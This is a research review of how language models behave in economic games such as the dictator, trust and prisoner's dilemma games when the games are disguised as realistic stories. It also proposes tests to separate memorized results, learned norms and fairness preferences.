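Cooperation varies widely with the story. In the prisoner's dilemma, language models usually cooperate more when given a realistic story than when given a bare table of payoffs. This is the opposite of what happened when a currency trade replaced the plain dictator game. The two trust studies below used only the plain game, so they provide a baseline for comparison with a disguised version but did not test one.

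### Trust in the plain game

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 play the sender in a trust game as 53 invented people, each with a name, age, job and background. It sent an average of 6.90 of its 10 dollars, compared with about 6.00 for people in earlier experiments. They also removed the receiver's chance to send money back, which leaves a dictator game with tripled gifts. People send 3.60 dollars in that game, but GPT-4 still sent 6.30.

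The prospect of getting money back accounts for 2.40 dollars of what people send, but only 0.60 of what GPT-4 sent. Xie and colleagues count this as a similarity because both send less when no money can come back, but most of GPT-4's transfer wasn't trust. Inequality aversion doesn't explain it either. If the other player starts with nothing and gifts are tripled, giving 2.50 leaves both players with 7.50, while giving 6.30 leaves GPT-4 with 3.70 and the other player with 18.90.

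*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) through their public chat pages between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players start with 12 points. The sender passes 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the experimenter triples the amount. One version has a single round, and another has six rounds with the same partner. In a third, a die roll after each round can end the game early, so it lasts about four rounds on average. Players who look ahead should share more when they expect more rounds. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more in the six-round game than in the single round, but Bard did not.

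In the single-round game, the models sent about as much as the 82 women in an earlier laboratory experiment. They differed more from people in how much they returned and in how they played repeated rounds. Telling a model to be selfish or unselfish affected its play more than the choice of model or game did. The several hundred single-round games per model are weaker evidence than they seem, because each request had the model play both roles 30 times. When a model produces 30 games at once, the numbers may vary only because a varied list looks more plausible.

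A disguised trust game could use the same points, because they separate a habit of returning half from a wish for equal outcomes:

| Points sent | Receiver then holds | Return that repays the sender | Return that makes the players equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 (17%) | 8 (33%) |
| 8 | 36 | 8 (22%) | 16 (44%) |
| 12 | 48 | 12 (25%) | 24 (50%) |

Returning half of the receiver's points leaves the two players with equal amounts only if the sender passed on everything. The story is harder to write than the numbers, because it must give a reason for the goods to triple and leave the receiver free to keep them all. Loans and investments are the obvious settings, but both normally carry a duty to repay, which the plain game lacks.

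### Four games in five settings

Researchers have varied story and structure more fully in cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pool.

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, an early systematic comparison, Lorè and Heydari (2023) combined four two-player games with five settings and collected 300 answers per combination from each of three models. The games differ only in the ranking of four payoffs: R for each player if both cooperate, P for each if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating against a defector.

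| Game | Ranking of payoffs | Best choice for a selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect |
| Snowdrift, or Chicken | T > R > S > P | The opposite of what the other player does |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | The same as the other player |
| Prisoner's Delight | R > T > S > P | Cooperate |

The settings were a summit of two heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, talks between industry leaders about environmental rules, two colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends looking for a compromise. The prompts stated the payoffs, so the settings reframed the games without hiding them.

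GPT-3.5 defected most of the time, even in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting never pays. Its choices varied little, and more with the setting than with the game. The game mattered more for GPT-4. It generally cooperated in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and defected in the other two games, but when the players were friends it cooperated in all four. Its explanations cited the value of a lasting friendship, which was not part of the rules. LLaMA-2 responded to both the setting and the game.

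GPT-4 also tended to describe other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma. That may be why it defected in Snowdrift, where defecting is a mistake if the other player defects too. If so, it recalled the answer to the most famous of these games and applied it to a less famous one. A test using only the prisoner's dilemma would miss this form of recall.

### Six thousand stories for one dilemma

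Five settings are too few to show which features of a story matter. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 stories for every combination of ten topics, three relationships (allies, enemies or neutral parties) and two kinds of world (real or imaginary), 6,000 in all. The model wrote the stories in batches of ten. After each batch, it summarized every story in one line and was then prompted to write stories unlike those in the summaries. Every story was meant to have the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs without stating them: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one player defects.

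Three models then chose an action in each story, and the topic made a large difference:

| Stories | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 75% cooperated | 74% | 70% |
| US business | 30% | 38% | 43% |
| Sporting events | 26% | 44% | 50% |

GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral parties in 61% and with enemies in 44%. Setting the story in a real rather than an imaginary world had large effects in both directions, which seemed to cancel out on average. In stories about fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated with allies 98% of the time when the world was real and 37% when it was imaginary.

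Robinson and Burden showed the models each story twice, swapping which action was option A. The swap alone changed 15% of Llama's and Claude's choices and 21% of GPT-4o's. If they had shown each story only once, some of this variation would have looked like an effect of the story.

Recognizing the game did not by itself determine whether a model cooperated. Depending on the model, between 16.5% and 70.5% of the written justifications mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was only slightly different in those cases, and it still varied with the context when a model named the dilemma.

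Some of the variation may come from stories that describe a different game. In one printed example, two prime ministers decide whether to endorse a candidate in a US election. A leader who endorses alone suffers, but the story gives no benefit to the one who stays neutral, so the temptation to defect is missing. In another, two ancient empires enjoy "moderate growth" whether both arm or both invest in their economies. If such faults are more common in some topics than in others, some of the differences in the table come from the games rather than the stories.

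### Taking the story away

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared realistic stories with the bare payoffs behind them. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, 490 of them prisoner's dilemmas, and gave each outcome a numerical payoff. A program found that the payoffs were ranked correctly in 99.7% of scenarios. Two people read 30 of the stories without the payoffs and agreed on the type of game in 26.

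In the prisoner's dilemma stories, a model advising both sides recommended cooperation to both in 47% of cases on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only the payoff table, with the options renamed "Action A" and "Action B", most models defected almost every time. The next table gives the share of games that ended in the best joint outcome, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation.

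| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: story | Bare payoffs | Chicken: story | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 92% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 54% | 92% |

Across the 14 models tested both with and without a story, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from about 50% to 3% when they saw only the payoffs. In Chicken, the average hardly changed. The two players do best jointly in that game if both swerve, but this isn't an equilibrium, since either could gain by driving straight. Most models still swerved when they saw only numbers, so removing the story doesn't make models play equilibrium strategies in general. It led to defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever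 the other player does, but models stayed cautious in Chicken, where a crash is the worst outcome for both players.

The story also contains things that the table leaves out. In one scenario, two psychiatrists run a drug trial at different hospitals, and each can either explain the risks fully or pressure patients to sign. The payoffs cover the psychiatrists but not the patients. Suppose that defecting does harm h to outsiders and that a model gives their welfare a weight w. With Robinson and Burden's payoffs, defecting earns 2 extra points against a cooperator and 1 extra against a defector, so the model cooperates in either case if

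w · h > 2

Without the patients, the same model with the same preferences defects, because h is zero. A fairer comparison would use stories that affect nobody outside the game, or would include the outsiders' losses in the payoff table.

Cobben and colleagues tested an intermediate version that kept the story and added the payoffs to it. Across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the best joint outcome became 10.6 percentage points less common with the payoffs added, and roughly 25 points less common with the story removed. Visible payoffs therefore make some models more self-interested, especially the GPT-5 family, but removing the story appears to have a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were almost unaffected by the added numbers.

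### Why does the plain version work in opposite directions?

In the Federal Reserve study, OLMo 2 gave more in the plain dictator game than in the story version, but it cooperated less in the plain prisoner's dilemma than in the story version. Both results could come from the model recalling the standard lesson about each game. Textbooks usually use the prisoner's dilemma to show that a rational player defects, while the best-known finding about the dictator game is that people share.

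The content of the stories could also explain these results. A currency trader has a duty to make money, whereas a psychiatrist has a duty to patients. Robinson and Burden's results favor this explanation, because cooperation in a single disguised dilemma ranged from 26% to 75% depending on the model and topic. If a disguise worked mainly by blocking recall of the textbook answer, there would be less reason to expect cooperation to differ so much between sports and diplomacy. A commercial setting doesn't always make models selfish, though. The three models cooperated in 30% to 43% of the stories about US business, but in 54% to 67% of those about business in general.

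Cobben and colleagues' recognition test also counts against a simple memory account. When asked to classify the games, Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 91% of the time. Yet in the prisoner's dilemma stories, Gemini reached mutual cooperation in 18% of cases and Claude in 75%. Both models can identify the game, so that ability alone can't explain the difference, though they may not have identified it while choosing.

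The labels also matter. A dictator prompt has to make clear who gets what, so the generous option is easy to see. But in a table with two unnamed actions, a model has to work out which one is cooperative before it can prefer it. Cobben and colleagues changed the labels and removed the story at the same time. A test that kept the bare payoffs but named the actions "cooperate" and "defect" would show how much the labels contributed.

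### A long retelling and a short rewording

In one case, behavior held when Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the story of a public goods game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, they had seven copies of a model play the game for 15 rounds. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups, only one of which lets members reward or punish each other. Contributions grow by 60% before the group shares them. To check their main results, the researchers retold the game as a "community project initiative" in which community members invest in a shared project.

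Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.71 tokens per round in the original version and 18.79 in the retelling. The reasoning model o1-mini changed more, with free-riding (contributions of 5 tokens or fewer) falling from 69.3% to 45.7% of its decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the story did not significantly alter the models' core behavior, which fits Llama better than o1-mini.

The researchers ran the retelling once and the original five times, and o1-mini's single runs are hard to interpret. In another single run, they raised the growth of the pool from 60% to 150%, and o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.39 tokens to 1.43, even though players lose less on each token they contribute when the pool grows faster.

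Llama's stability is also less impressive than it looks. The new prompt kept the payoff formula and told players that success depended on how well the group collaborated, but Llama was already giving 94% of its tokens and had little room to give more. A story that gave players a reason to hold back, such as rival firms funding a shared laboratory, would have been a harder test. Llama also nearly always joined the group with punishments, so its contributions may have been partly self-interested.

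In a voting task, a much smaller change had a far larger effect. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of the same vote, in which everyone chooses A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if B gets less than half the votes. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to one wording and 68.8% of answers to the other. Each figure comes from 1,640 answers, 20 per model.

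The first wording begins with the fact that choosing A guarantees survival. In the second, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B, so a reader has to infer that A is always safe. The second wording also leaves an exact tie undefined, though this hardly matters in a vote by all of humanity.

Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but everyone also survives if everyone chooses A. The second wording connects universal survival only with B, so a model that doesn't work through the cases could easily overlook that A can achieve it too. Consistent with this explanation, models with visible reasoning chose B 0.3% of the time under the first wording and 25.4% under the second, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% for the rest. But the two groups may contain different models, so reasoning isn't necessarily the cause. The shift also varied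 by model family. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%.

The amount of new text is therefore a poor predictor of how strongly a disguise will affect choices. The community project replaced all of the game's vocabulary but left the incentives just as easy to read, while the voting task kept its vocabulary but made one important fact harder to see. A disguise for a fairness game can also obscure an important fact, as the currency trade did by not stating the buyer's gain.

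### From cooperation back to fairness

Cooperation depends on what a player expects from the other, which limits what these results can tell us about the dictator game. Take Robinson and Burden's payoffs and a player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, cooperating is worth 3q − 5α(1 − q), and defecting is worth 5(1 − β)q + (1 − q). The player cooperates if

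q(5β − 2) > (1 − q)(1 + 5α)

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, this requires q to be above 78%. The same player splits equally in the plain dictator game, where expectations about the other player don't matter. A story about enemies could therefore stop this player from cooperating without changing the preference for equal outcomes.

This may be why relationships had such different effects in two of the studies. In Robinson and Burden's study, GPT-4o cooperated far more with allies than with enemies, but in the Federal Reserve study's yen story, whether the buyer was a best friend or an acquaintance made almost no difference. An ally is more likely than an enemy to cooperate in return, whereas the friend buying yen has no comparable choice. The results could also differ because the studies used different models, or because the contrast between allies and enemies is much stronger than that between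 best friends and acquaintances.

Researchers also need to test fairness games with many stories. One dilemma can produce cooperation rates from 26% to 75%, so a single currency trade or rent negotiation can't show how a model divides money in disguised games generally.

A disguised trust game could test the role of expectations, because its two players face different problems. The sender has to guess what the other player will do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, the receiver knows what the sender did and the sender can't respond, as in the dictator game. If stories about allies and enemies affect choices by changing expectations about the other player, they should change how much a model sends but not how much it returns after receiving the same amount. If the amount returned changes too, the story has probably also changed what the model treats as owed to the other player.

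## What would persistence or collapse show?

A model that splits equally in the plain dictator game may still do so under a new story (persistence) or may stop (collapse). Either result has several possible explanations. A researcher learns more by first writing down what each explanation predicts for several tests, then running the tests on which the predictions differ.

### Predictions for four tests

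To test whether a model is repeating a memorized result, a researcher must specify which result, because textbooks contain two. A model that repeats the equilibrium gives nothing in the plain dictator game, so disguising the game can only raise its gift or leave it at zero. A model that repeats how people behave in laboratories gives up to half, and disguising the game should lower its gift. Araujo and Uhlig call these two patterns of play Spock Mode and Human Mode. Unless a researcher separates them, memorization can explain a change in either direction. Both directions occur in the Federal Reserve study by Cook and colleagues, where OLMo 2 gave less in the currency trade and Gemma 3 gave more in the rent stories.

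The two kinds of recall can also cancel out in the average. For example, a model might give 0 points in half of its plain games and 50 in the others, for an average of 25. If a disguise makes it give 25 every time, the average stays the same even though every choice has changed.

The table below assumes that the disguise hides the game and that the model understands the rules. The first three tests use a dictator game with 100 points. In the last test, the model is the responder in an ultimatum game.

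| Explanation | New story, same payoffs | Game's name added to the new story | Recipient starts with 40 points | Rejecting an offer pays 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled equilibrium | Gift rises or stays at 0 | Gift returns to 0 | Gift stays at 0 | Accepts every offer, as before |
| Recalled laboratory behavior | Gift falls | Gift returns to its plain level | Gift stays near its plain level | Threshold stays near 30 |
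| Learned norm | Gift depends on whether the story calls for sharing | Little change | 50 if the norm is to split the sum, 30 if it is to leave both with the same | Little change if the norm is to refuse insulting offers |
| Preference for equal outcomes | No change | No change | Gift falls to 30 | Threshold moves with the payoffs |

Changing only the story separates a preference for equal outcomes from the other explanations, but does little to separate recalled laboratory behavior from a norm. Adding the game's name separates those two better. Unequal starting amounts separate a habit of halving the sum from a concern for what each player ends up with. Changing the payoffs does the same for responders. Bin Tareaf tested twelve models, and responders' thresholds followed the payoffs in only one of them.

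### How much does one collapse tell us?

Bayes' rule gives a rough answer. If the three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of each after a collapse is the probability of a collapse under that explanation, divided by the sum of those probabilities for all three. The figures in the second column below are invented for illustration. "Memorized result" here means recalled laboratory behavior, because a model that recalled the equilibrium would not choose an equal split even in the undisguised game.

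| Explanation | Probability of a collapse | Probability of the explanation after a collapse | After persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized result | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Learned norm | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Outcome preference | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

A collapse lowers the probability of an outcome preference from 1 in 3 to 1 in 17. It barely separates the other two explanations, moving their odds from 1:1 to 9:7, because a collapse is likely under both.

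A second collapse under a different story would not help much. Even if the two results were independent, the probabilities would be 0.62 for a memorized result, 0.37 for a norm and 0.01 for a preference. Adding the game's name to the first story is a better second test. Suppose the name restores the equal split with probability 0.8 if the model memorized it, 0.2 if it follows a norm and 0.1 if it has a preference. If the equal split then returns when the name is added, the probabilities become 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01.

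### Other causes of persistence

The disguise may have failed. Suppose it hides the game only half of the time, and that a model with a memorized result splits equally whenever it recognizes the game. The probability of a collapse given a memorized result then drops from 0.9 to 0.45. The probability of an outcome preference after persistence falls from 0.69 to 0.51, and that of a memorized result rises from 0.08 to 0.31. After a collapse, a learned norm would be more probable than a memorized result, at 0.56 against 0.36. The value of either result therefore depends on how well the disguise works, which researchers have to measure separately with recognition probes.

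Light rewording is a weak test. Liu and colleagues paraphrased the materials of a trust game for four models, and in another version replaced names with general descriptions. Their score was the probability that the models' data and the human data would lead to the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. It was 0.352 with the original text, 0.321 with the paraphrase and 0.345 without names. Both versions kept the original amounts, response options and story structure, so a model could recognize the game as easily as before.

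Liu and colleagues also asked two models to identify the study. DeepSeek V3.2 identified it in 95% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 65%, but both reproduced human behavior poorly. The researchers conclude that recognition does not explain their results. The poor match is evidence against the models recalling how people played in the laboratory, but they may still have recalled the equilibrium. A model that remembers that a selfish sender sends nothing would identify the game and still play very differently from people.

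The model may also default to the midpoint. Dodivers and Rafai interpret ChatGPT-3.5's equal splits this way, and such a habit would persist in any story that asks for a number between 0 and 100. The lack of real money may strengthen it. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) describes an online experiment with 1,195 people, whose choices clustered more tightly around an equal split when the money was hypothetical than when £1 was at stake. A replication with 308 people and £5 found the same pattern. A language model always plays for hypothetical money, so its equal splits could persist across stories because nothing is at stake.

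Researchers could give the model something closer to a real stake. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and they tended to avoid tedious ones. In a dictator game, a model could therefore divide ten tedious tasks between itself and another model, and then do its own share.

Finally, training may have taught the model to share in every setting. Developers first train a model to predict text and then, in post-training, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Coopshift* (2026) studies how post-training affects cooperation by comparing 21 checkpoints (versions of models saved at different stages) from seven families of open-weight models. The same design would suit disguised dictator games. If a model began to split equally only after post-training, and did so in all the stories at once, post-training would be a more likely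 cause than memory of a textbook. If the earlier checkpoint already split equally in the plain version but not in the stories, memory would be the better explanation.

Some indirect evidence suggests that post-training has an effect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 well-known games. The models played competitive games in similar ways but differed in how much they cooperated. Developers train on much of the same public text, so the differences in cooperation may come from post-training, although private data could also explain them. The paper cites an experiment on moral decisions in which training on human feedback strengthened the models' existing biases. One was a bias toward inaction of 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people.

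A model that has learned to split every sum equally would pass any test that changes only the story, but would fail a test that gives the players unequal starting amounts.

### Other causes of collapse

A model may misread the new story. Suppose this happens 30% of the time and always ends the equal split. The probability of a collapse under an outcome preference then rises from 0.1 to 0.37. The probabilities under the other two explanations rise less, so the probability of an outcome preference after a collapse is 0.18, three times what it would be without misreading.

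People also misread instructions, even ones that are simpler than a story about discounts or rents. In a working-paper version of the study on hypothetical money, Brañas-Garza reports that many of the 299 participants failed to understand that they would not receive the money, and that only explicit wording removed the confusion.

A comprehension check can detect such errors. The researcher asks the model what each party would end up with after several possible choices, and compares the answers with the payoff table. These questions belong in a separate session, because calculating the payoffs just before choosing may increase the influence of money on the model's choice. If a model fails the check for one story, its data on the others could still be useful.

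The new story may also call for a different norm. Researchers can test this by asking people about the story before giving it to a model. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* uses a method devised by the economists Krupka and Weber, in which people rate how socially appropriate each action is and earn money if they match the most common rating. The payment gives people a reason to report what they think others consider appropriate rather than their own opinion.

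If people rate an equal split as most appropriate in the plain version but no discount as most appropriate in a currency trade, a model that has learned their norms should show a collapse. If they rate an equal split highest in both, a learned norm is a poor explanation of the collapse. A stricter test is to compare the ratings with the model's giving across many stories. A model that follows social norms should give the most in the stories where people consider giving most appropriate.

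### Could a widely applied norm be a preference?

One might object that a norm a model has learned from text and applies widely is not really different from a fairness preference. People also learn to share from parents, stories and schools, and we don't conclude that their concern for fairness is just memorized.

Some philosophical views support this objection. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has desires if assuming it has them explains its behavior well. They stress that this view does not require consciousness or intelligence. An interpretationist could attribute a desire for equality to a model that splits equally in hundreds of stories, wherever the habit came from. The memorized-result explanation is closer to the view that models are like libraries or printing presses,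 which pass on what people have written.

Other philosophers ask for more than behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both a model's dispositions to act and its internal representations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over whether models have real capacities or only match patterns to deep disagreements about language and cognition. If so, results from games can't fully settle those disputes.

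The usual reply to the objection is that a preference should follow outcomes even when the wording changes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies this standard to choices between earlier and later rewards. The paper argues that a model "is responding to surface form" if its choice flips when the options are called x and y instead of a and b. Most of the 30 models tested were almost perfectly stable under this change when the choice was clear, but several were less stable when it was close. Their reactions to different scenarios varied more, with some models shifting by more than 20 percentage points and others barely moving.

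*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about economic content, such as trading risk against return in an orderly way, from indifference to details that should not matter. A model can have the first without the second, so consistent choices within one format don't show that it would choose the same way in another. In the dictator game, for example, a model might respond sensibly to every change in the amounts but still give less when the prompt calls the recipient a buyer.

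The reply is sound, but it is too strict if it means that wording must never matter. People give more when the alternative is to "steal" the money, and most of us would still say they care about fairness. The reply also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome includes who earned the money, a giver who keeps more after winning a quiz is still choosing based on outcomes. Researchers have to define outcomes before the experiment. Otherwise they could explain away any collapse by adding another feature of the story to the definition.

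A norm of splitting the sum and a preference for equal outcomes lead to different choices when the players start with unequal amounts. A model that gives 30 in that case, adjusts its threshold when the payoffs change, and does both in many unfamiliar stories would behave as we would expect if it preferred equal outcomes. It might have learned all of this from text. The objection would then be right that calling it a norm or a preference doesn't change what we expect the model to do.

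Teo would still see a difference in how the model reaches its choice. He argues that a model prompted to act fairly only recombines examples of fair behavior in its training text. But one could say the same of any fair choice a model makes, prompted or not, so his argument needs evidence about processes inside the model.

### Changing altruism from the inside

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* offers evidence of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers began with pairs of dictator-game prompts that differed in one word, such as "generous" or "selfish". Changing that word changed the average gift by 27 percentage points.

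They then looked for internal differences between the two versions. Write h for the model's internal activity at one of its layers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, expresses this activity as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable idea. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ. The researchers measured how strongly it was involved in the contrast by

Aᵢ = (h(generous) − h(selfish)) · dᵢ

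They repeated this for eight more pairs with different amounts and wordings, and kept only features that ranked high and had the same sign in all nine pairs. From these they selected 2,048 features, 0.024% of the total.

To test whether the features affect gifts, the researchers ran the model with the generous prompt but gave selected features the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics, lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Changing 327 features more active in quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, lowered it by 1.0 point. Changing a similar number chosen at random from the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6 points.

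The researchers also combined both groups of features into one direction and added it, with strength α, to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. A positive α moved gifts toward an equal split, and a negative α moved them toward zero. The same direction also changed the model's choices in other games. As the sender in a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without the added direction, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Ultimatum offers, minimum acceptable offers and contributions to a public good shifted in the same way. Answers to three short arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the direction does not simply push every number up or down.

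This is good evidence that the model reuses some internal features across several games, but weaker evidence that these features represent fairness. The researchers labeled a feature as fairness-related if any of the words it promotes most strongly were on a list that includes "equal" and "fair" but also "half", "middle" and "50". One of their example features promotes "intermediate" and "middle". Such a feature could produce an equal split in a model that merely picks the midpoint.

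A version that quadruples gifts can help tell these possibilities apart. A direction for equality should pull gifts toward 20 dollars out of 100, one for the midpoint should pull them toward 50, and one for generosity should raise them further.

The direction also comes from prompts that assign a role, so it may reflect how the model acts out the words "generous" and "selfish", while its nearly equal split under a neutral prompt may have another cause. Changing a feature can alter a choice even if the model doesn't normally use that feature to make it.

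In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. In their ultimatum game, 40 simulated responders accepted or rejected offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100, and the researchers strengthened features or directions associated with altruism. Across this and three other tasks, internal changes often had more effect than simple role instructions, but the advantage shrank when the prompts included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. However, the responder's role may not measure altruism well, because both an altruist and a selfish player may accept a low offer.

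### Could internal evidence link plain and disguised versions?

Tests of the altruism direction used only plain versions of the games, so they don't show whether the model uses the same features when a game is disguised. The control vector from the Federal Reserve study did carry over from a currency trade to a plain game, but that result doesn't rule out recall.

A more direct test would be to find the features that determine the gift in the plain version, remove them while the model plays a disguised version, and see whether the gift changes by a similar amount. The researcher would then do the reverse, starting from the disguised version. If removal changes the gift in both tests, the two choices depend on some of the same features. If it changes only the plain gift, the choices probably have different sources.

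The test should use unequal starting amounts, so that an equal outcome no longer requires giving half. If the model answers "50" in both versions, its last layers may look alike because they produce the same number, even if the model recalled it in one version and worked it out in the other.

Researchers could also look for a direction in the model's activity that represents knowledge of the game. They would compare its activity on prompts that name the "dictator game" with its activity on prompts that are identical except for an invented name, then remove the difference while the model plays. If the model then gives less in the plain version but not in the disguised one, recall probably contributes only to giving in the plain version. If neither amount changes, the model may not need its knowledge of the literature, or the researchers may have missed part of what represents that knowledge.

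Even convincing evidence that a model uses the same internal process for the plain and disguised versions would not show why it does. The model could be applying the same norm to both, comparing the same outcomes, or recognizing both games. Internal evidence is therefore most useful alongside behavioral tests where these explanations lead to different predictions.

### An experiment that could separate them

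One experiment could combine the four tests. It would mainly use a dictator game with 100 points, presented in a plain version and in about 40 stories. Each story would have four versions, because the recipient would start with either nothing or 40 points, and the game would carry either its real name or an invented one. With 50 answers per version, the stories would require about 8,000 answers per model.

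1. Before any model plays, independent readers check that every story has the same players, moves, order, knowledge and payoffs as the plain version.
2. People rate how appropriate each gift is in each version, using the Krupka–Weber method. The researchers keep a mix of stories in which people favor equal outcomes and stories in which they don't.
3. In separate sessions, each model answers questions about the payoffs and says what the description resembles, with ordinary situations as a baseline.
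4. The researchers publish their predictions, exclusion rules and margins, and then run the games.

For each model, they could then fit

g = a + b·n + c·e + d·N

where g is the gift, n is the gift that people rate as most appropriate, and e is the gift that makes the players equal, either 50 or 30. N is 1 if the prompt contains the game's real name and 0 if it contains the invented one. A model that follows social norms should have b near 1 and the other two coefficients near zero. For a preference for equal outcomes, c should be near 1. Recalled laboratory behavior should make d positive, and a recalled equilibrium should make it negative. A model that always answers "half" would have a near 50 and all three coefficients near zero.

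The formula can separate n from e only if people's ratings sometimes favor unequal outcomes, for example because the giver earned the 100 points. The coefficient d is informative only for stories where the model rarely recognizes the game on its own.

Researchers need an equivalence test to claim that an equal split persists, because an ordinary test may find no significant difference only for lack of data. An equivalence test checks whether the difference falls within a margin chosen in advance as small enough to ignore. Bin Tareaf used a margin of five percentage points to compare dictator gifts from models and people, and none of his twelve models matched the human average. With the same margin, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between gifts in the story and plain versions would have to lie entirely between −5 and +5 points.

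The number of stories matters more than the number of answers. If the difference varies between stories with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval extends about 1.7 × 15/√k points on each side of the average, where k is the number of stories. Even if the average difference is zero, the interval fits within the margin only if k is at least 27. Repeating a single story, such as one about a currency trade, a thousand times would not narrow the interval. The researchers would also need to report the whole distribution of gifts, not just the average.

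A second part would test responders with fewer stories and a fixed schedule of offers. Responders who rejected an offer would get either nothing or 40 points. In the 40-point version, the proposer would also get 40, so inequality aversion could not explain a threshold below 40. The stories would again include comprehension checks and both kinds of name.

Human participants should play the same stories for both real and hypothetical money. Their choices would show how much variation between stories is compatible with an ordinary human concern for fairness. If people's average gifts differ by 20 points between two stories, a similar difference in a model is a poor reason to deny that the model has a fairness preference.
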